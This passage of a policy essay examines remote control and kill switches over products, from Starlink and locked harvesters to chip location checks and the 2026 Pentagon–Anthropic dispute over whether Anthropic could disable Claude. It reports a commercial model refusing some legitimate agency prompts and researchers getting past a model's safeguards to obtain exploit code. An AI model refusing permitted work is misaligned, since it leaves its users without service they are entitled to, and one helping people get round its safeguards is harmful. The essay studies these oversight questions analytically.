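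For several days Russian units relied mainly on older means of communication. On February 9 Beskrestnov announced that Russia had begun sending its own satellite terminals to the front in large numbers, but these do not appear to have made up for the loss of Starlink. In June Euromaidan Press still described Russia's drone force as hobbled, and linked the cut-off to a large increase in Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines that Russia had been unable to match. The same article also credits Ukraine's better targeting software, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the cut-off.

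Russian engineers could not solve the problem by removing the link, because a Starlink terminal is useless without SpaceX's service. Their army could only switch to another supplier, which it did within days, but the replacement was considerably worse. A company that uses an AI model on the developer's servers depends on that developer in the same way.

Ukraine also depends on a supplier that can restrict its service. In September 2022 Musk declined a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. A Ukrainian presidential adviser later denounced the decision, but the army kept using Starlink because it had nothing comparable.

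### Harvesters that would not start

In the spring of 2022, Russian soldiers took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealership in the occupied city of Melitopol. CNN reported that May that the soldiers had sent some of the machines to Chechnya, more than 1,100 km away, and that dealership staff could track them by GPS. When the combine harvesters arrived, they would not start because someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, a local contact it did not name for safety reasons, said the thieves were looking for consultants who could bypass the lock. The contact thought the thieves could still make money by selling the machines for parts.

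The lock probably destroyed much of the stolen machines' value, but it did not recover them, and it may not have lasted. A harvester can cut wheat without a network connection, so a person with the right software and enough time can remove the lock and keep the harvester.

Lawful owners had already been doing something similar. Motherboard reported in 2017 that American farmers were installing unauthorized software, some of it from Ukraine, on John Deere tractors to repair them without the company's permission. These farmers kept their tractors but worked around the vendor's control, which they objected to.

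### A bus in a mine and a rumor about a fighter jet

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and diagnose faults, and that this access extended to the system controlling the battery and power supply. In theory Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

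Ruter reported the capability but no misuse of it. Yutong said it obeyed the law wherever its vehicles ran and used their data for maintenance and improvement. The comparison is also weaker evidence about China than it appears, because remote updates are becoming normal on new vehicles from any country and one of the buses was three years older than the other.

The transport authority Ruter announced no plan to withdraw its Yutong buses. It said it would set stricter security requirements for future purchases and develop firewalls to keep control local. It also wanted to delay incoming signals so that its staff could examine updates before they reached the buses. If this works, Ruter will keep the remote channel but control it in place of the vendor. Repairs of software faults, including security faults, might then be slower.

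After the United States paused military aid and intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, people in Europe began asking whether Washington could also disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said the aircraft had no kill switch. Belgium's chief of defense said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defense ministry said Switzerland could use its aircraft and their weapons without anyone's consent. No public evidence contradicts these statements.

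The denials did not address the operators' real dependence, which is on maintenance. F-35 operators rely on the United States for software updates and on a shared international pool for spare parts. They also need mission data files, prepared by laboratories at an air base in Florida, to help the aircraft recognize enemy radars. An air force that lost this support could still fly at first, but within months it would have fewer working aircraft and less current data on the enemy. A hacker could not cause this decline with a forged command, and the owner could not prevent it by removing a radio.

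Portugal's defense minister expressed doubts about buying the F-35, and Canada ordered a review of its plan to buy 88. Spain dropped the aircraft from consideration that August, though it also wanted to spend its defense money in Europe. Denmark had perhaps the best reason to worry, because President Trump wanted to take Greenland from it. The chairman of its parliament's defense committee said publicly that he regretted his part in choosing the F-35, but Denmark still announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more.

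### China's questions to Nvidia

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run advanced AI. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification features on advanced chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On July 31 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and said unnamed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

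Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied within a week in a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He wrote that Nvidia's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have any, because a switch built into hardware is a permanent weakness that the user cannot control and hackers would look for. Strategic Air Command had objected to destruct links on its missiles for much the same reason. Reber accepted features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

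It is hard to tell how far fear of a switch affected sales, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and an accusation against Nvidia serves that purpose whether or not it is true. The companies kept buying Nvidia's chips when they could. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays Reuters reports that about 600,000 H200 chips, which are more powerful than the H20, were in Hong Kong waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had allowed some in but had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000.

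Smuggling is further evidence that some buyers, those who pay smugglers for American chips, are not much afraid of what the chips might contain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it infers the amount of undetected smuggling from detected cases.

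Chinese firms can also rent computing power abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment, which is more control than the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of having. Firms that rent this way accept that control in exchange for the computing power.

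### Checking where a chip is

American lawmakers want to know where exported chips end up. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, notes that smugglers can divert it at each step. Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues compared physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They judged that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification were good enough.

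In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply, which the chip signs to prove its identity. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 500 km. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber.

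Someone who interferes with the network can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Interference can therefore make a chip that is where it should be look suspicious, but it cannot make a smuggled chip appear to be in Singapore. To do that, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another device in Singapore answer with it.

The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. But pings can only indicate that something is wrong, so CSET recommends adding a small number of inspections. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how many smugglers the system would deter.

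The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) makes the security case against such a system. The part of the chip that signs the reply is an isolated area meant to protect sensitive data even when the rest of the computer is compromised, and a new network path to it might give attackers a way in. Attackers could also target the 39 to 500 servers that send the pings, by flooding them with traffic or tampering with delays. Smugglers could put their chips where the location estimate is ambiguous.

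The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for location checks, replies that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and would not reveal what the chip was computing. It adds that chip operators already collect more invasive data, such as each chip's power consumption and temperature. This reply addresses fears of spying by the system's owners well, but it does less to address R Street's worry about intruders. R Street describes a possible weakness and has not demonstrated an attack, so whether intruders could exploit it probably depends on how well engineers build the system.

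### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House version (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Early drafts would also have required officials to assess further mechanisms, which, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, could have checked what a chip was computing, slowed it down or shut it off.

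Later drafts dropped the order to study a stop but kept the monitoring, a separation that is hard to make on trains and drones because the two functions share links. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June for the annual defense bill, says that nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause does not ban such mechanisms, so a future official might still claim the power to require them.

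Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department choose among on-site audits, attestations by trusted companies and ping-based checks. It also changes what happens when a chip stops responding. If a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rule may require a report to the department's export-control office after allowing time for repairs, but the chip keeps working in the meantime. An enemy who blocked the pings would cause investigations and paperwork but could not shut down a data center.

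The delay also gives smugglers time. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that the deadline for requiring the first mechanisms grew from 180 days to a year, and suspects pressure from industry. Rehman also objects to "periodic" inspections, because only random or very short-notice visits would stop a company from moving chips before the inspector arrives. The rule "includes" a reporting requirement in the March text that Rehman quotes, but "may include" one in Huizenga's June text.

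The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, recalls Nvidia's private reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

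Lawmakers and advocates said spying allegations involving Nvidia had made new chip laws more likely (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had already accepted the three bills and that the full text could appear within days. As of December 4 the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

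On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Faisal says that the software can track processors for American government audits. The requirement is consistent with the letter of Reber's post, since tracking software is not a kill switch. It also suggests that Nvidia does not expect many customers to leave.

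Other companies are less confident. ITI, a technology industry group, argued in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would give the impression that American control was deepening and push important customers toward alternatives. It is unclear whether those customers have any. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. If Huawei had to get chips this way, it probably had few to spare for foreign buyers.

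Huizenga's text still provides for the possibility that monitoring will drive buyers to foreign suppliers. It requires the Commerce Department to assess foreign competition every year, and allows a waiver if chips without such controls become plentiful enough abroad and other export powers cannot deal with the problem. The monitoring would therefore be easiest to abandon once buyers had a real choice of supplier, when it would also be most likely to drive them away.

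### Chips whose license runs out

Location checks can show the authorities that a chip is not where it should be, but they cannot disable it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, describes a stronger control. A secure module on the chip would check that the chip had approved internal software and a valid operating license signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. The license would expire after a set time, and without a new one the chip would stop working or slow down. An issuer who believed that smugglers had taken a chip could decline to renew its license.

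A chip that needs a renewable license stops by default when it loses contact with the issuer, so nobody has to get a shutdown order through to a hostile owner. Scattered mines that are required to self-destruct work on the same principle, except that the issuer of a license can extend the deadline. The license requirement also makes the chip useless without its issuer's continued approval, much like a Starlink terminal, whereas a chip that needs no license works by itself, as a harvester does.

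Licenses can avoid most of the usual danger from jamming, because a chip needs a new one only occasionally. With offline licensing, the owner could load the new license by hand, without connecting the chip to a network. The remaining danger is an attack that stops the issuer from producing licenses. Suppose that such an attack lasts three days and licenses expire at an even rate through the year.

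| License terms | Chips stopped by a three-day outage | Average time a smuggled chip keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed on the last day | 10% | 15 days |
| 30 days, renewed 7 days early | None | 18.5 days |
| 365 days, renewed on the last day | 0.8% | 6 months |

With early renewal, every chip has at least seven days left on its license. Honest owners can therefore keep using their chips through a week-long outage, and smugglers gain only three and a half days on average. A year-long license protects honest owners slightly less well against this attack and gives smugglers about ten times as long.

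A thief who stole the key for signing licenses could forge them to keep chips running that the issuer wanted to stop, which is the opposite of what a forged destruct order would do. This would threaten regulators far more than customers. The owner of a smuggled chip can also spend months in a laboratory trying to bypass its controls. Aarne, Fist and Withers accept that existing security features would have to be considerably stronger before anyone could rely on them against a determined state.

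They also argue that the mechanism needs no secret monitoring or insecure backdoor, since buyers would know the terms in advance. This answers China's charge of deceit against Nvidia. It does not fully answer Reber's objection, because a mechanism that buyers know about can still have flaws. A criminal who broke into the issuer's systems and blocked renewals for longer than the safety margin could shut down an industry.

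For a foreign buyer, though, the main threat is probably the license issuer acting lawfully. No technical safeguard helps if the American government decides during a trade dispute to let a country's licenses lapse. Sharing the power to refuse to renew licenses among several governments would reassure buyers, but it would also make refusal slower and easier to block.

One way to persuade reluctant buyers is to offer them access to more chips. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook, a collection of American policy proposals, suggests letting some customers import additional chips, up to a limit of around 1,700, if those chips have a "High Security" certificate. It lists location checks and usage metering among the ways to earn the certificate. Customers who had no other way to get the chips might well accept such terms, as Russian soldiers and Chinese cloud customers accepted worse ones.

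The bargain is weaker for anyone who already has chips. Chips in use today have no license that can expire, and designers cannot add hardware to them after sale. If licensing began, a buyer who distrusted the issuer could pay extra for older chips, at least until those became too slow compared with newer ones.

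## The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Foreign buyers of American chips have reason to fear that the US government will lawfully cut them off. In 2026 the Pentagon raised a similar fear about an American company, Anthropic. It argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation, and it barred the models from its supply chain. Anthropic answered that it could not reach a model once it was running on military systems. Two courts have since ruled in opposite directions, under different laws.

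### From a usage policy to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

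In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. A promise to obey the law would not have replaced the limit on weapons, because the Pentagon's directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon.

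On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors would never hold a veto over his department, and he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

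Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Meanwhile the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, a contradiction the company pointed out in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

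### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon, he wrote, would then be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

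Michael relied on two incidents. He said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders offered to allow exceptions to a red line if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a military contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Media reports in the court record connect these questions to the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

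The proposed phone call is the closest thing in this record to an oversight channel during a mission. A commander who could not get through would have had to hold back or break the contract, so the military understandably disliked the idea. But the call was only a way to get permission, and Claude would have kept working if the commander had gone ahead without calling.

Anthropic gave its technical answer in sworn declarations, chiefly from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, which does not change by itself. Anthropic also cannot see what the military types into it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The company had no technical way to enforce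 its usage policy and could not directly observe whether the military was following it.

The government did not rebut any of this. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

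This was an awkward defense for a company founded to make AI safer. To show that it was no threat to its customer, Anthropic had to explain that it could neither detect nor prevent a breach of the two limits it had set. The military presumably could still monitor and stop the models, but Anthropic could not, much as only the operator of a fiber-optic drone can control it.

Claude Gov already worked this way before anyone accused Anthropic of planning sabotage, probably because armed forces do not let suppliers remotely access classified systems. The case therefore shows how useful the lack of a link became once the customer turned hostile, rather than a vendor cutting a link in response to an attack.

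### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on attacks through suppliers | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
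| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Did not invalidate the designation |
| Outcome | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

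Judge Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly. The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, such as ending the Pentagon's purchases of Claude, and she found no sign that he had. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew partly because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

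Lin also concluded that officials had not acted as if they thought Anthropic might poison its software. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

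Thayer (2026), a supporter of the designation, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to the practical uncertainty a military faces when a critical AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product. Thayer had filed a brief for the government in the other case.

In that case the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law much more broadly than Lin had read the older one. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On this reading neither word requires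 a bad motive, so the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and Anthropic builds and licenses Claude so that customers may not use it for certain things.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the department considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the rulings conflict more over why the government acted than over what Section 3252 means.

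Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that by "manipulate" Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the law's list. She did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

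The majority's definition could cover almost any vendor that sets terms, because every software company arranges and controls how its product works. Henderson's would not cover a company that openly announced it would shut off its software in battle, although an army would have good reason to keep such software out. Her answer to this problem is stronger than it first appears, because the Pentagon can refuse to buy from that company without calling it a security threat, but it is weaker when the software arrives inside another contractor's product. Government lawyers raised the subcontractor problem in California, but Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already seemed to offer ways to deal with it.

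On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures, including the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

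### Control through the next version

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer can keep an old model that no outsider can interfere with, but the model falls further behind with each new release, much as an F-35 becomes less useful without American updates.

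New versions are therefore an oversight channel, but a slow one that depends on the customer's approval. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the new model with prompts that imitate real uses and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. The new version goes into service only if the Pentagon approves it, which is much the same power that Oslo's transport authority wanted over its Chinese buses.

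This gives a vendor much less control than a kill switch would. The vendor cannot act during an operation or single out one mission, and a customer who rejects a new version still has the old one. There is also no signal for an enemy to jam or forge.

Unlike a remote switch, though, training works even where the maker has no link to the model. A model that has learned to refuse a task will refuse it on a classified network or a jammed battlefield. The vendor makes that decision before delivery, as the maker of a self-destructing mine does, and cannot take it back. The federal court for the Northern District of California heard about a mild example. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Nobody there seems to have suspected malice, but the agency needed help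 from Anthropic, which worked with it and other companies to fix the problem.

Refusals of this kind troubled the majority, which described a "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The worry is reasonable because testers can try only a sample of the situations a model will meet, and a refusal they miss might first appear in combat. A vendor that wanted to hide a refusal could presumably make it harder to find.

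However, the government offered no evidence in California that its own testing was inadequate, and its search of existing Anthropic technology for intrusions had found no reported evidence of wrongdoing. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Every AI company that supplies the military trains its own models and could hide something in them. The danger of a poisoned update is a reason to test every supplier's models carefully, but it does not explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

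### A quarrel over who decides

The Pentagon may have regarded Anthropic's control over its product as a security weakness, just as Strategic Air Command regarded a destruct link on its missiles. The memo supports this reading, since Michael described a supplier that could disable a weapon system from outside. Anthropic's best reply was that it had no means of doing so.

Much of the evidence favors the rival reading, that the two sides were fighting over contract terms and the talk of shutdown came afterward. The same restrictions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and in that time the department cleared Anthropic for secret work and identified no supply chain risk. Hegseth's ultimatum concerned a contract clause, and he complained about a "veto". He said nothing at the February meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to compromise. The threatened use of the Defense Production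 Act would have made the Pentagon more dependent on Anthropic's models. Even the D.C. Circuit majority, which accepted the security argument, found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused to sign.

The government's lawyers, however, argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, which implies that signing would not have removed the danger. Judge Lin treated this as a concession that agreeing would not have saved Anthropic. But Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, and that deal would have left Anthropic training the models as before. The Pentagon would probably have accepted Anthropic's ability to alter future models if the company had promised not to object to lawful uses.

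The government's June order barring foreigners from two of Anthropic's models fits this reading, because it relied on the kind of vendor control that Michael had warned about in March. The government evidently accepted a vendor's ability to shut off its models when it could order the vendor to do so.

The case is thus fairly weak evidence that armies reject vendor oversight channels in themselves, and much better evidence that they reject a vendor's say over how they use a product. This matters for AI shutdown because a switch that a government controls through a company may remain in place where one that the company controls for its own reasons does not.

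Whatever the Pentagon's motive was, the arguments still affect vendors. In California, Anthropic's lack of access helped defeat the government's main claim, and a company with a working remote switch could not have made that defense. In the earlier calculation, this raises K, the liability a vendor can expect if it keeps control, relative to R, the liability if it does not. But if training a model and setting terms for it already count as manipulation, as under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, giving up the switch does not protect a vendor that still imposes limits. A vendor is then safest if it imposes no limits that the Pentagon dislikes, whether or not it keeps the switch.

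More than a hundred corporate customers also contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, which had nothing to do with weapons. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. These firms were avoiding a supplier in political trouble, and nothing suggests that they were comparing products by whether the vendor could turn them off.

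### Terms for the next supplier

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break on February 27. The companies' public quarrel over the deal hints at its terms. In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticizing a competitor's contract. His description was fair if the layer does not restrict what the military can do. If it does, the Pentagon accepted a technical limit from OpenAI on the same day it punished Anthropic over a contractual one. Lin's order recounts the memo but does not explain how the layer works or who controls it.

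It is also unclear how much of Claude's work any single company has taken over. Several contractors had built Claude into their products, and each had to find its own substitute or wait for the courts. GenAI.mil, the platform at the center of the original negotiations, had almost 1.7 million users by July and was due to get more models, according to a headline listed beside Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. A platform that offers several companies' models gives the Pentagon some protection against losing any one of them, whether through a vendor's refusal, a technical failure or the Pentagon's own decision.

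The main purchasing rule is still Hegseth's January 9 memorandum. It requires "any lawful use" language in any Pentagon contract for AI services, so a vendor that signs can no longer set the kind of contractual limit on lawful use that Anthropic defended. The quoted requirement does not cover remote access, the vendor's power to withdraw a model it hosts, or what the vendor trains a model to refuse. A company could sign such a contract and still deliver a model that refused to help select targets, at least until the Pentagon's testers discovered the refusals.

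The September ruling partly fills that gap. Because the majority counts training as a way to manipulate a product, Hegseth could try to use the 2018 law against a vendor whose models refuse too much, even if its contract permits everything. But he need not use this power, and the ruling does not define how much refusal is too much. A cautious company would train its military models to refuse as little as possible. The Pentagon would have to train the models itself, or at least retrain the ones it buys, to be free of vendors' influence over new versions.

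## AI models that run beyond their developer's reach

Retraining a model requires its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their best models, but developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so anyone with enough computing power can run, copy or retrain those models without permission. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are also public, but the weights are enough to run a model beyond its developer's reach.

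| | Hosted by the developer | On-premises | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers, within its privacy rules | Only what the customer passes on | Only what users choose to report |
| What it can change | Filters and the model itself, at any time | Nothing, unless the customer installs a new version | Nothing in copies that people have already downloaded |
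| What it can stop | One account or the whole service | Nothing directly, though it can withhold new versions | Nothing, though it can stop publishing |
| Who can stop a running copy | The developer, or a government acting through it | The customer | Whoever runs that copy |

The on-premises column describes an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Claude. Other vendors may keep more access under their contracts.

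The open-weight column applies when people run the model on their own machines. Many instead rent access from a company that hosts it, and that company can monitor their use and cut off their access. But these customers can take the same model to another host or run it themselves, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic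 could not check users' nationality, so it decided to cut off Americans too.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the department most likely used a kind of letter that imposes an export license requirement immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but officials had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

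The administration and Anthropic disagreed about why the government had restricted Fable. Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes its stated reason harder to accept. The Pentagon was also still fighting Anthropic in court.

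On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1, about 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also diverted more innocent coding requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained that Fable was worse at coding after its return and refused basic biology questions.

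The oversight channel worked in one respect, in that Anthropic withdrew a model that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people, then corrected its safeguards remotely. Monitoring also helped, since the company was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the safeguards. It admitted that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers", presumably because some do not want a vendor to store their data.

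However, one of the eight models that matched Fable's demonstration was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models. The order did not cover it, and nobody could have recalled downloaded copies. For 19 days, the authorities kept the system they could reach shut down while a less capable one they could not reach stayed in use. Such a shutdown selects for systems beyond the authorities' reach, even if nobody intends it.

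Anthropic and OpenAI were both affected. On June 26, AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that OpenAI was limiting the first release of its next model to the United States.

### Where the customers went

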